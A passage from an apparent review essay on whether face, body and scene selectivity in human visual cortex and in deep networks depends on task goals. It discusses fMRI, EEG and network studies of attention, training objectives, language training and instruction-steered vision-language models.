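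One of Bugatus and colleagues' three tasks was an exception, as Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) point out in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*. Attention changed the category patterns in the visual cortex when people saw two overlaid pictures from different categories and had to attend to one. In the other two tasks, people saw one picture at a time.

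When two pictures compete, boosting the response to one and weakening the response to the other is enough to change the combined pattern, without any change in tuning. People rarely see one object alone on a blank background, so experiments with single objects may underestimate how much a task affects the visual cortex in everyday life.

Several other studies also found smaller task effects in visual regions. *Task modulation of the 2-pathway characterization* (2019) reviews earlier work in which either the shape or the colour of an object was relevant. The parietal cortex was more sensitive than the occipitotemporal cortex to which feature was relevant. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* tested 13 people on two tasks with similar demands on attention, spotting an odd one out and spotting a repeat (one-back). Object categories were at least as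 easy to decode in the one-back task, which could simply mean that holding an image in memory produces a stronger signal.

*Adaptive coding in the human brain* found that object-responsive cortex was unaffected by which feature of an object mattered. But activity there didn't reliably reveal either feature, so the result can't show whether a feature's relevance changes how the region represents it.

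### When tasks do sharpen a distinction

A few experiments suggest that visual regions amplify the differences that matter for a task. Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, showed people clips of animals in the wild and asked them to attend either to what the animal was doing or to what kind of animal it was. According to Poncet and colleagues' summary, attending to behaviour made response patterns for different actions easier to tell apart, and attending to the kind of animal did the same for different animals. This is closer to a tuning change than to a general increase in gain, because it favours one distinction over another. The behaviour task resembles the jogger's problem, where what the dog is doing matters more than its breed. However, people may have looked at different parts of the clips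 in the two tasks.

*Dynamic categorization rules alter representations in human visual cortex* (2024) used unfamiliar shapes that people sorted according to changing rules. In visual areas that contain maps of the visual field, responses to shapes on opposite sides of the current category boundary became more distinct, especially for shapes near the boundary. Larger changes went with better performance. The result shows that visual cortex can adjust to a rule unrelated to natural categories, although these areas are not face or scene regions.

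Poncet and colleagues looked for the same effect with familiar things. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 17 people, who decided either whether each photograph showed an animal or whether it showed a bird. The signals for birds and other animals were indistinguishable when people looked for any animal, but began to differ about 250 milliseconds after the photograph appeared when they had to identify birds. Each photograph was shown for only 150 milliseconds, which left little time to look around it.

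The difference probably didn't come from the answer, even though birds and other animals needed different buttons only in the bird task. Animals and vehicles also needed different buttons only in the animal task, yet the difference between their signals did not depend on the task. Poncet and colleagues think that tasks change the representation only when a distinction is hard to make. Scalp recordings can't show whether the change took place in face, body or scene regions, or further forward in the brain.

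The delay is typical. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* (Hebart, Bankson and colleagues, 2018) combined fMRI with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, and also found that the task affected object representations late. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, the task changed the size of the signal, not the nature of the representation, and this effect grew at later stages of the visual hierarchy.

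McKee (2014) recorded neurons in monkeys during a categorisation task and during passive viewing. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex were significantly more selective for the categories during the task. In the inferior temporal cortex, which contains the monkey's face patches, the effect was weak and slow to appear. Because the recordings were from single neurons, the weak effect can't be due to voxels mixing signals from cells with different preferences.

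### Giving pictures a new use

In the experiments with face and scene fonts, people learned to use familiar pictures as letters. In one, published in 2019, Lea Martin and colleagues taught 12 adults to read a script whose letters were photographs of houses. After two weeks of training, strings of houses evoked a stronger response than before in the region for written words, but not in the parahippocampal place area (PPA).

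The change came with two weeks of learning, so it isn't evidence of goal-dependence. A better test would scan trained readers while they read the houses, then again while they judged the same houses as buildings. If the word region responded much more during reading, and the PPA responded much more during the building task, the goal would have to be responsible.

### How much of the change belongs to the regions themselves

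Apart from the driving study, these experiments mostly switched between judgements people made while lying still, often by pressing a button. None of them had people use the same pictures first to work out how to get past someone and then how to interact with them. On Ritchie and colleagues' account, this kind of switch should matter most, so small effects of switching from a colour judgement to a size judgement don't refute it. But the positive results don't confirm it either, because people were told which category mattered when they were asked to search for vehicles or sort birds from other animals.

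There is good evidence that tasks change how strongly the FFA responds, by as much as 79% on average, but little evidence that they change which category it prefers. The EBA's tuning also looks stable, though it has been tested less. The PPA may be more flexible. Besides the driving study, *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* reports that activity in the parahippocampal cortex, which contains the PPA, reflected how similar objects were in meaning only when people were judging their meaning. But the relationship was very weak (a rank correlation of 0.046), and the driving study has too many other differences to establish whether the PPA is more flexible.

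In the parietal and prefrontal cortex, a change of task can replace one pattern of similarities between responses with another. Nothing comparable has been found in the face, body or scene regions. Their late and mostly modest changes look more like feedback from the parietal and prefrontal cortex than like a new code for each goal. That much goal-dependence is compatible with both Kanwisher's version of the category view and the feature view. The behavioural view requires more goal-dependence, especially in the face region, where the evidence for a change in tuning is weakest.

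## Does the training objective decide which selective units a network develops?

A training objective permanently shapes a network's weights, so it is the closest thing an image-only network has to a lasting goal. If selectivity reflects what a visual system is for, networks trained to do different things with similar images should develop different selective units. They do to some extent, but face units also appear under objectives that don't refer to faces, and most studies change something else along with the objective.

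### One network, two jobs

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a single network both to identify people from their faces and to sort objects into categories. The design reserved no units for either task. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other, so the two seem to need different features.

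To find out how the combined network divided its filters between face and object recognition, the team silenced them one at a time and measured how much worse the network became at each task. They used the results to rank the filters in each layer by importance to each task, then silenced the top filters for one task together. In the later layers, silencing the top face filters harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and silencing the top object filters did the reverse. The earlier layers mostly served both tasks.

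This method, unlike a localizer, picks out the filters that the network needs for faces, whatever else they respond to. The result therefore meets Prince and colleagues' stricter standard for representation.

Visual categories other than faces also separated from objects, but to varying degrees, so giving a category its own training task doesn't guarantee complete separation.

The two tasks differ in more than image category. Identifying people requires telling apart thousands of very similar faces, while sorting objects mostly requires telling apart things that look quite different. The "face" filters might therefore be filters for fine distinctions, as Gauthier's expertise account would suggest. The design also can't separate the effect of category from the effect of use, because every face was used to identify someone and no object was. Training a network to judge both identity and gaze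 direction from the same faces would be more informative, since the use would change while the category stayed the same.

A network can develop face-selective units without a training objective specific to faces. Dyck (2025) found separate face-selective and body-selective units in a network trained only to recognise objects, along with units that had mixed preferences. The mixed units helped about equally to predict responses in human face areas and body areas. Self-supervised networks also develop face-selective units.

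Changing the mix of tasks can still change how a network represents faces. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects, then tested how they represented objects that look like faces. Those representations were more like people's in networks that had learned to categorise objects. Seeing faces in objects such as electrical sockets may therefore be a by-product of having to recognise objects as well as faces.

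### Face units before any training

Baek and colleagues found face units in untrained networks, so the training objective can't be the only source of these units. They gave AlexNet random weights 100 times and showed each version grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (p < 0.001). Chance alone would produce no more than about 22, because a thousandth of the units is about 43 and only half of the chance differences would favour faces.

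The units responded less to scrambled faces and to pictures that kept the texture of a face but lost its layout. They also responded more to several new sets of faces than to non-faces. In one network, a simple classifier that used only the 465 face units detected faces about as well as one that used the whole layer.

Baek and colleagues also found units in an untrained network that were selective for categories other than faces. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes they tested, 39 had selective units, including gazanias, a kind of flower. Classes tended to have more selective units when the layer responded similarly to all their images (a correlation of 0.59). A random filter still responds more to some patterns than to others, so some units can prefer images that share a simple layout. General visual features are the easiest explanation for these units, since an untrained network hasn't learned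 categories or which properties matter for a goal.

Later work with stricter tests casts doubt on how robust selective units in untrained networks are. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested 20 untrained networks (four architectures, each with five sets of random weights). They required a much larger difference between a unit's responses to its preferred category and to every other category (t > 7, or p of about 7 × 10⁻¹²), and the preference had to hold on a separate set of images. All the trained networks had face, body and scene units that passed, while the untrained networks had none. With a looser threshold (t > 3), some units in untrained networks qualified, but their preferences did not consistently hold on the new images. Janini and Cichy found the same in an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional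 network.

The choice of images may explain part of the disagreement. Baek and colleagues' non-face images included no scenes or whole bodies, and they checked their units mainly with new faces. A unit that responded slightly more to pale ovals could pass that check but fail when tested with other pale, rounded things. Random weights seem to produce a weak bias towards faces, but a preference that holds across different sets of images requires training.

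Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNet to classify images from three versions of ImageNet. Face selectivity fell when the network learned 500 classes whose pictures contained no recognisable faces. It also fell with the original ImageNet, which contains many faces but has no class for them, and rose when the team added face pictures. Even then, the network had fewer face units than before training, although it detected faces better. Baek and colleagues think that training sharpened the strongly selective units and removed the weak ones.

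Prince and colleagues' AlexNet developed face units from ImageNet photographs without any labels, which suggests that the objective doesn't have to explicitly reward telling faces apart from other things. A classifier can ignore a face next to a seat belt if the belt is enough to get the label right, but the face is more useful to a network that has to distinguish every photograph from every other.

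### What language adds

Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, compared two versions of ResNet-50. One had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs. The other had gone through further training on the same photographs, in which it also had to produce a numerical representation of language for each one. Lu and Wang ran a localizer on both and checked the selective units on images they had held back. In one late layer, language training increased the share of selective units for every category they tested:

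| Preferred images | Vision only | With language |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

On average, however, the selective units in the language-trained network had weaker preferences, especially in the later layers. The same pattern appeared in CLIP.

Lu and Wang conclude that language broadens the tuning of individual units, but the averages could also fall without any unit becoming less selective. For example, if two units in a hundred each score 0.6 on a selectivity index and training adds five weakly selective units that score 0.2, the average of all seven is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2) / 7, or about 0.31, although the original two haven't changed. Tracking the same units before and after the extra training would show which explanation is right. Training the vision-only network for the same additional time would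 help show whether some of the change comes from longer training rather than from language.

The result at least shows that objectives can affect the number of selective units and the strength of their preferences in opposite directions, so the number of face units alone doesn't show how face-selective a network is. The result is also relevant to Wen and Bi's proposal that language is one of the behaviours that organise the visual cortex. A network trained to link pictures to words has more category-selective units, as one would expect if naming things makes their categories relevant.

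Whether language does the same in people is harder to test. In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the human occipitotemporal cortex with three networks that share an architecture but learned from different amounts of language. CLIP learned from images paired with descriptive sentences, ResNet-50 from images with one-word labels, and MoCo from images alone. (Lu and Wang call their ResNet-50 "purely visual", but people chose its 1,000 labels in a human language.) For each network, Chen and colleagues calculated how much its responses to the two objects in every pair differed, then correlated these differences with the corresponding ones in the brain.

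The study used four fMRI datasets. In the first, 26 hearing people named pictures aloud, and in the second, 32 people deaf from early in life named the same pictures in sign language. In the third, 33 people saw grey pictures of fruits and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red. The fourth was the THINGS data from three people. In all four, CLIP explained some of the brain's pattern that neither of the other networks could. This extra match was stronger in the left hemisphere, which is usually more important for language, and did not differ detectably between the hearing and deaf groups.

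People in the first two datasets were naming the pictures, so language might have affected their visual responses only because they were using it at the time. The THINGS volunteers only had to look at the centre of the screen and respond to occasional artificial images. CLIP's advantage in their data suggests that language has a more lasting influence on visual responses, although the volunteers may have named the pictures silently without being asked to.

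CLIP also learned from far more images than the others did. According to Chen and colleagues, when Wang and colleagues earlier trained a CLIP-style network and an image-only network on the same 15 million images, much of CLIP's advantage disappeared. The remaining advantage was mainly around the EBA and FFA. Language training may help to predict these regions partly because captions describe how people interact, which would fit the behavioural view.

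Chen and colleagues' data from 33 stroke patients provide better evidence that language itself is involved. Patients with more damage to the fibres connecting the occipitotemporal cortex to the left angular gyrus, a language region, had visual responses that matched CLIP less well and MoCo better. If the damage had only made the brain signals noisier, both matches should have worsened. However, the evidence is a correlation across patients whose strokes also differed in other ways. It also concerns the overall pattern of responses to objects, and doesn't show that language creates face or body regions.

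### Recognising what someone is doing

Naming is only one use of vision. Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025), in *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, trained networks to recognise 121 human actions from video frames. An ordinary network received whole frames. A second network had two streams, one that received only the person's body against black and another that received only the background, with the person removed and the gap filled in. They trained the two-stream network to minimise the sum of three errors:

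L = L(body) + L + L(combined)

The first two terms are the errors each stream makes alone, and the third is the error when the network adds their outputs. Kitchens predict cooking, so with only the combined term, the network could rely on the kitchen and learn little about how people move when they cook. The separate terms force each stream to keep improving even when the other already gives the right answer.

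Aglinskas and Anzellotti then compared the networks with 28 people on 50 of the actions. Each video had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

| | Whole frame | Body only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Two streams | 66.3% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Two streams, with motion | 75.0% | 73.8% | 38.8% |
| People | 98.4% | 93.9% | 76.3% |

The ordinary network was trained to recognise actions but could not recognise them from bodies alone. This counts against the idea that a behaviourally useful objective is enough to produce behaviourally useful units. Training favours whatever predicts the answer in the training images, which may be the room. However, unlike the two-stream network, the ordinary network had not been trained on bodies against black backgrounds, so some of its failure may come from the unfamiliar format. The researchers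 could check this by training it on all three kinds of frame.

An ordinary network with an extra stream for motion has about as many weights as the two-stream network but scored only 57.5%, so size doesn't explain the two-stream network's advantage on whole frames. The extra error terms might explain it, regardless of what the streams contain. A control network could test this by training separate streams on the left and right halves of each frame. If it improved as much, the division into bodies and scenes would not explain the advantage.

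Aglinskas and Anzellotti argue that category-selectivity in the brain is an adaptation that improves behaviour, not a result of the statistics of what people see. Their networks support the claim that processing bodies and scenes separately can be useful, but they don't show that an action objective produces this separation, because the researchers built the separate streams and another program had already cut out the bodies. Dobs and colleagues' result is better evidence on that point because their network developed its own division.

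### Networks that look around or act

A network trained to navigate, grasp or control a body would test the behavioural view more directly. It might need to represent where it can walk or what it can hold, but have little need to name anything. The most relevant studies compare networks with brain activity but don't look for selective units.

In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the contents of the next glimpse of a scene. The glimpses followed simulated human eye movements, and a pretrained network turned each one into a list of visual features. A version with memory for earlier glimpses matched the human ventral visual cortex better than networks of the same architecture trained to name the objects in a scene or to predict the meaning of its caption. Because the architecture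 stayed the same, the training objective is a likely reason for the difference.

Learning what tends to appear together in a scene is useful for navigation, but learning to predict a scene is different from learning to act in it. Some versions also received the direction and size of each eye movement. This helped them learn how scenes are laid out but did not reliably make their representations more brain-like. It worsened the match with the cortex in versions without memory, and in versions with memory its effect depended on which network had supplied the features. The simulated eye movements came from a model of where people look, so human interests affected the training images, as they do in photographs.

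In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (2026), Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues compared general vision-language models with similar models trained further to operate computer interfaces, using fMRI recordings from 32 people playing simple video games. They gave all the models frames from the games, with instructions that emphasised either choosing an action or reasoning about the situation, and then used the models' internal activity to predict the players' brain activity.

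The two kinds of model predicted activity across the whole brain about equally well, but they differed in how much each instruction added beyond the other. In the general models, these unique contributions were similar, at 12.4% for action and 9.5% for reasoning. In the action-trained models, they were 25.6% for action and −8.2% for reasoning, which means that adding activity from the reasoning instruction made predictions for new data worse. The imbalance was greatest in frontal and motor areas.

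Training for action may therefore reorganise a model's activity without making it a better overall match to the brain. But the action-trained models started from an older generation of model than the main general model, so action training was not the only difference. The researchers also measured each model's activity at its last position, after it had combined the images with any text, so the results don't show whether units that respond to faces, doors or enemies in the image changed their preferences.

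Oota and colleagues also tested a network that had learned to play games by trial and error, which seems closer to having a behavioural goal. It predicted brain activity very poorly, with a correlation of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for the general models without instructions. However, they based the prediction only on how often the network chose each action, not on the activity of its units, so the result is weak evidence about what it had learned to see.

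None of this shows whether units in action-trained networks track categories or properties that matter for action. To find out, researchers could train networks of the same design on the same scenes, some to name objects, some to steer and others to pick things up, then show them all the same broad set of images. A unit that grouped a crowd with a fence because both block the way would be tracking a property that matters for action, while one that grouped the crowd with a portrait of one person would look more like a detector for people.

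If the networks received only images, even that experiment would test lasting relevance but not goal-dependence. Dobs and colleagues' network has the same limit. Both tasks shaped its weights, but its face filters respond the same way to a photograph of a woman holding a cup whether the experimenter wants to know who she is or what she is holding.

The effects of training make it more plausible that faces and bodies have the lasting relevance that Ritchie and colleagues allow for. But these effects fit the category view equally well if evolution and experience favoured recognising faces.

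## Does a network unit respond differently when only the task changes?

A network can respond differently to the same photograph only if it has some other input. In 2018 and 2020, researchers supplied that input by multiplying the responses of a network's filters by factors chosen to suit a target category. In 2023 they sent the target back through feedback connections, and in 2026 two groups used ordinary text. Responses to the same image changed in every case, but not always in the part of the network where researchers usually look for face and scene units.

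### Turning filters up and down

Stefan Treue and Julio Martinez-Trujillo had proposed that attention multiplies a neuron's activity up or down according to how much the neuron prefers the thing attended to. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, applied this rule to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. A filter's response r becomes

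new r = r × (1 + βt)

Here t is the filter's tuning value for the target category. It is positive if the filter responds more to that category than it does on average, and negative if it responds less. β is the strength of attention. If the target is "dog" and β is 0.5, the rule multiplies a filter's responses by 1.4 if its tuning value is 0.8, and by 0.8 if its tuning value is −0.4.

Lindsay and Miller replaced the network's output layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, one per category. They tested these on difficult images, made by overlaying two photographs or putting four in a grid. Without attention, the classifiers were right 64.4% of the time on overlaid images and 55.6% on grids, compared with 50% for guessing on either type. Applying attention at the last convolutional layer, with the best strength for each category, raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid images and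 22.8 on grids. Attention helped less at earlier layers.

This form of attention is designed to change gain at the layer where it acts. But units in the next layer combine many filters, so their preferences can change. Suppose a unit adds up two filters, one responding 6 to a dog and 1 to a car, the other 1 to the dog and 5 to the car. The unit responds 7 to the dog and 6 to the car, so it prefers the dog. If attention to cars multiplies the first filter by 0.8 and the second by 1.4, the unit responds 6.2 to the dog and 7.8 to the car, so it now prefers the car. The arithmetic is the same as for a voxel that pools two neurons, but here a single unit has changed its tuning.

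Lindsay and Miller looked for such effects by showing the network striped patterns at different orientations. Increasing the responses of filters that preferred an orientation in one layer did not reliably increase the responses of filters that preferred it in the next. Some later filters responded more whenever the stripes matched the attended orientation, even if they normally responded least to that orientation. This may be a change in tuning, but the analysis used only responses to the attended orientation, so a filter whose gain had risen for every orientation would give the same result.

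They also calculated how a small rise in each filter's activity would affect the network's tendency to report each category. These effects had a correlation with the filters' tuning values of only about 0.2 in early layers and 0.5 in late ones. Even in the last four layers, raising the activity of some filters that strongly preferred a category made the network less likely to report it. Scaling the filters by these effects improved performance more than scaling them by their tuning values in the middle layers, and about as much in the last layers.

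Lindsay and Miller propose an experiment to test whether the brain's attention follows neurons' preferences or their usefulness for the task. Subjects report either whether stripes of a given orientation are present or what colour those stripes are. If attention follows preference, it should boost the same neurons in both tasks, because the attended orientation is the same; if it follows usefulness, it should boost different ones. In VGG-16, the filters' contributions to the two tasks were unrelated or slightly opposed. The design avoids a weakness of many attention experiments, in which the thing to attend to and the purpose of attending change together.

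Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, let training choose the factors. They inserted 512 attention weights after the fourth of VGG-16's five blocks of layers, one for each filter, and left the rest of the network unchanged:

new rₖ = aₖ × rₖ

Each weight aₖ starts at 1 and can't become negative. For instance, if the weights for "cat" were 1.5 for a filter that responds to fur and 0.2 for one that responds to metal, a response of 4 from the fur filter would become 6, and a response of 5 from the metal filter would become 1.

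The team trained a separate set of weights for each target category. During training, they multiplied each error on a picture of the target by α and each error on any other picture by (1 − α)/(N − 1), where N is the number of categories (1,000). With α = 0.001, every category counts equally. With α = 0.5, the target counts as much as the other 999 categories together, so if the target is Chihuahua, an error on a Chihuahua counts 999 times as much as the same error on a teapot. With α = 1, only errors on the target count.

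One demonstration used a well-known photograph of a Dalmatian that many people can't make out until someone tells them what it shows. The ordinary network's best guess was "shower curtain", at 5%. With the attention weights for Dalmatians, its best guess was "dalmatian", at 55%.

Across 200 targets, larger values of α produced more hits and more false alarms with ordinary photographs, blended pairs and unaltered photographs known to fool networks. The network was best at telling pictures with the target from pictures without it at α = 0.5 for the first two sets and 0.999 for the third. Above those values, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra hits.

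Increasing gain, the strength of units' responses, may be enough to improve performance on such tasks. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* examined attention to a place instead of a category, also in a network. Stronger responses improved performance, but shifting or shrinking the area of the image that units respond to, by about as much as happens in primates, did not.

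### Feedback from the output layer

Konkle and Alvarez (2023), in *Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections*, added connections from AlexNet's later layers back to its earlier ones. They trained the network on ImageNet to classify each photograph twice, once without feedback and once with it. On the second pass, a unit that receives feedback F gives

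new r = r + r × F

Training determines which later-layer features raise or lower which earlier-layer features. Feedback has no effect where r is zero, so it can strengthen a response but can't create one by itself.

Konkle and Alvarez gave the network a goal by replacing the output layer's feedback with a pattern they chose, such as the average output for many pictures of the target category. They tested it on pairs of photographs, either side by side or overlaid. Without a goal, the version with the most feedback connections identified the target in 24.5% of the side-by-side pairs and 5.1% of the overlaid ones. With the target category's average output as feedback, at three times the learned strength, those figures rose to 68.9% and 51.8%.

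When the goal was a category in neither photograph, the network almost never reported it. Versions that added the feedback instead of multiplying by it made more false alarms. Luo, Roads and Love also used multiplication, and their false alarms rose, but they counted a false alarm whenever the target was among the network's five best guesses. Konkle and Alvarez counted one only when the target was the single best guess, which is a more lenient test.

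In 1999, Kathleen O'Craven, Paul Downing and Nancy Kanwisher showed people a face and a house combined in one picture. Face regions in the brain responded more when people attended to the face, and scene regions responded more when they attended to the house. Konkle and Alvarez also gave their network a composite picture of this kind and tested face-tuned and scene-tuned units in a late layer. The units' responses to the same picture changed with the goal, in the same way as the human regions' responses.

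This is direct evidence that a face unit's response to a fixed image can depend on the task signal, but it doesn't show that the unit's preference changed. The result would be the same if the unit's responses to everything had grown by half, or if the unit had received a stronger signal from the face and a weaker one from the house. The feedback also alters earlier layers, which could change a late unit's tuning, but a test with only one kind of composite picture can't show whether it does.

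A later feedback model also seems to rely on gain. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* reports evidence of attention-invariant tuning and attention-driven modulation in the model's units.

### Putting text inside the vision encoder

Text can express many more goals than a list of categories can, but in most vision-language models, including Topo-Omni, the text never reaches the vision encoder. An instruction therefore could not have changed how the face units in Topo-Omni's encoder responded, although AlKhamissi and colleagues could suppress or drive those units.

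Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, fed text into the encoder itself. They started with DINOv2, a vision transformer with 12 blocks of layers, and kept all its weights fixed. In every other block they added a new layer through which each image patch could draw on the words of a prompt. The new layers have 21 million weights. Each one adds an update to a patch's list of numbers, z:

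new z = z + tanh(α) × u

The update u depends on both the patch and the prompt. The gate, tanh(α), lies between −1 and 1 and controls how strongly the prompt affects the network. It starts at zero, so before training the network behaves exactly like DINOv2. The network was then trained to pick out the patches that belong to whatever the prompt describes.

To measure the effect, the team used an image editor to add objects to photographs of six kinds of scene. Objects added to kitchens included a fruit bowl, a blender and a bottle of olive oil. Given one kitchen with a fruit bowl, the network had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among kitchens that mostly contained other objects. DINOv2 succeeded 43.7% of the time, because it mostly matched the scenes rather than the added objects. The new network succeeded 96.0% of the time when given a prompt describing the target object. Its accuracy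 fell by 48.3 percentage points, almost to DINOv2's level, when the prompt described the wrong object.

The size of the change varied across the encoder's blocks. Ruthardt and colleagues compared the altered network's summary of each image with the original network's after every block. In DINOv2, the two summaries stayed similar until the last few blocks, then diverged sharply. In SigLIP, another encoder, they differed most in the middle blocks and then became more similar again.

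Prompts also changed which images the network treated as similar. In a plot of the network's summaries of 500 photographs from eight classes, each class formed its own cluster when there was no text. The prompt "animal" brought the animals together and separated them from everything else. The prompt "eye" put people with the animals, although people had previously been closer to the inanimate objects. A single gain change across the whole summary could not do this, because it would leave the relative distances between images unchanged.

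The network learned to find whatever the prompt describes, so it may mainly add a signal that the image contains a match, which could explain much of this regrouping. With the prompt "eye", that signal would be present for people, dogs and birds and absent for sofas, which is enough to produce two clusters. It would also be enough to find the other kitchens with fruit bowls. Changes deep inside the encoder don't seem essential for that test, because a version that added text only after DINOv2's last layer still scored 93.3%. But that version did much worse at recognising individual objects, such as one particular mug, scoring 36.6% against 58.1%.

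Ruthardt and colleagues measured summaries of whole images and the network's attention to patches, not the responses of single units. Their design allows a unit to change its tuning, because the update is added and varies with the patch. But the plots can't show whether a unit that normally responds to dog faces starts to respond to human faces when the prompt is "eye", or whether other units produce the whole effect.

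### A mark on the relevant object

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied two ordinary vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The vision encoder in these models receives no text, but Song and colleagues placed the instruction before the image, so the text could affect the representations at the image's positions in the language module. Every change they report occurs in the language module, after the encoder has finished.

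Their main test images contained three simple coloured shapes, and the instructions were questions about the number of red shapes, whether there was a circle, or which shape was above the green square. For every layer, the team trained a simple classifier to tell from the layer's activations at an object's image positions whether it was relevant to the question. A red heart is relevant to a question about red shapes but not to one about blue shapes, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising hearts.

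Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that the effect occurs in early to middle layers. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer when there was no text, or when the text described all three objects or three absent ones.

To test whether the model used this information, Song and colleagues averaged the difference between an object's representation when it was relevant and when it was not. They added this average difference to an irrelevant object, or subtracted it from a relevant one, across 15 consecutive layers. In Qwen, adding it to a shape that wasn't green could make the model count two green shapes instead of one. The intervention changed about 60% of previously correct answers to counting questions and nearly all answers to the other two kinds. Random changes of the same size had less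 effect. The average difference calculated from coloured shapes also worked on 100 photographs of everyday scenes.

A match between a word in the question and an object can't fully explain the mark. It could explain the mark for the question about red shapes, which contains the word "red", but the question about what is above the green square doesn't name the relevant shape. Only the mark from spatial questions like this one transferred poorly to counting, though, so the model may use more than one kind of mark.

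If a learned direction counts as a unit, this one changes its tuning when only the task changes. It responds more strongly to the red heart than to the green triangle when the question is about red shapes, and more strongly to the green triangle when the question is about green shapes. No fixed category or visible feature describes what it responds to. It is close to a pure signal of relevance, in the narrow sense of whether the question is about that shape.

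### Stronger coding of shape or colour

Song and colleagues also tested whether the instruction changed the coding of an object's visible properties. They computed a direction for each shape and colour by averaging the representations of all objects with that property and subtracting the average for all objects. They used no text in this step. An object's score on the "square" direction measures how strongly its representation encodes squareness.

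The instruction to focus on shape raised each object's score for its own shape, and the instruction to focus on colour did the same for colour. Compared with the colour instruction, the shape instruction also lowered objects' scores for shapes that weren't in the image.

A gain change would explain both effects. Suppose squares score 3 on the "square" direction and other shapes score −0.6. Multiplying both by 1.2 gives 3.6 and −0.72, so squares rise, other shapes fall, and squares still score higher. But single elements of a layer often respond to several properties, so a gain change in one feature can change an element's tuning. An element that responds 2 to anything red and 3 to anything square responds more to a blue square than to a red circle. If a colour question doubles the contribution of colour, the red circle produces 4 and the blue square still produces 3. Changing weights have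 a similar effect in the model that Ritchie and colleagues propose. Song and colleagues did not follow single elements, so they didn't test whether their tuning changes in this way.

A further test with one object per image measured how strongly shape and colour influenced which objects had similar representations. Colour had more influence after a question about colour, but shape remained the stronger influence under both questions. Tasks also usually change the relative influence of properties in human occipitotemporal cortex, without replacing one property with another.

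The late layers could amplify properties that the instruction did not mention. When the question was which object lay to the left of a blue square, they amplified their representation of that object's shape and colour. This began several layers after the relevance mark first became detectable, which suggests that the model picks out the object before amplifying its properties.

Holding the relevant object's representation fixed from a given layer onwards made the model less confident of the correct answer, even when this began in the last layers, so later processing at those positions matters. However, fixing the representation stops every change there, including ones unrelated to shape or colour. In a more specific test with a consistent result, adding a shape or colour direction to the relevant object affected the model's confidence much more than adding it to the other object did.

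### Neurons that matter for one task

Another way to look for task effects is to find which units a model needs for each task. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same photographs with four kinds of instruction: answering a question, reading text, writing a caption and matching the image to a caption. For each task, they ranked neurons by how much each one pushed the model towards the correct answer, and by how much that push shrank when they disrupted the attention components that mattered most for the task.

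Silencing the top 1% of neurons reduced performance by an average of 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen, compared with 1.2% and 2.0% for random neurons. The most important neurons were often shared by several tasks. Silencing these shared neurons usually reduced performance more than silencing neurons that mattered for only one task.

These neurons are in the language module, and Wang and colleagues measured them at the last position, after the model had combined the image with the instruction. They are therefore at least as likely to help word the answer as to process the image. A neuron's importance to a task is also different from its response to an image. A neuron could respond identically to a face under all four instructions and still matter only for captions, because the rest of the model uses its output only when writing them. The results therefore show that different tasks depend on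 partly different neurons, but not that any neuron's visual preference changes.

### Matching instructions to brain regions

If a model's activity changes with the instruction, some instructions might make that activity more like a particular brain region's. In *Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)*, Oota, Jindal and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models ten instructions for each photograph, such as describing the image, naming its main colour or counting the animals. They used the models' activity to predict the fMRI responses of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset.

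In two of the models, the instruction to describe the image gave the best predictions in the EBA, PPA and FFA. In the third, it gave the best predictions mainly in the EBA. The question about colour gave the best predictions in early visual regions in two models. But most of the variation that one instruction could explain could also be explained by another, so the activity they produced differed less than one might expect from such different questions.

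The study used the same brain recordings for every instruction. The people in the scanner never switched from describing a picture to naming its colour, so the study can't show that the FFA changes with the task. The advantage of captions may also come from their length. Oota, Jindal and colleagues averaged each model's activity over the words it produced, and a sentence about a woman and her dog contains more information than the single word "green". A description that mentions people, places and actions would help to predict activity in face, body and scene regions whether those regions track categories or what matters for behaviour.

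### What changes in a face unit, and what counts as a goal

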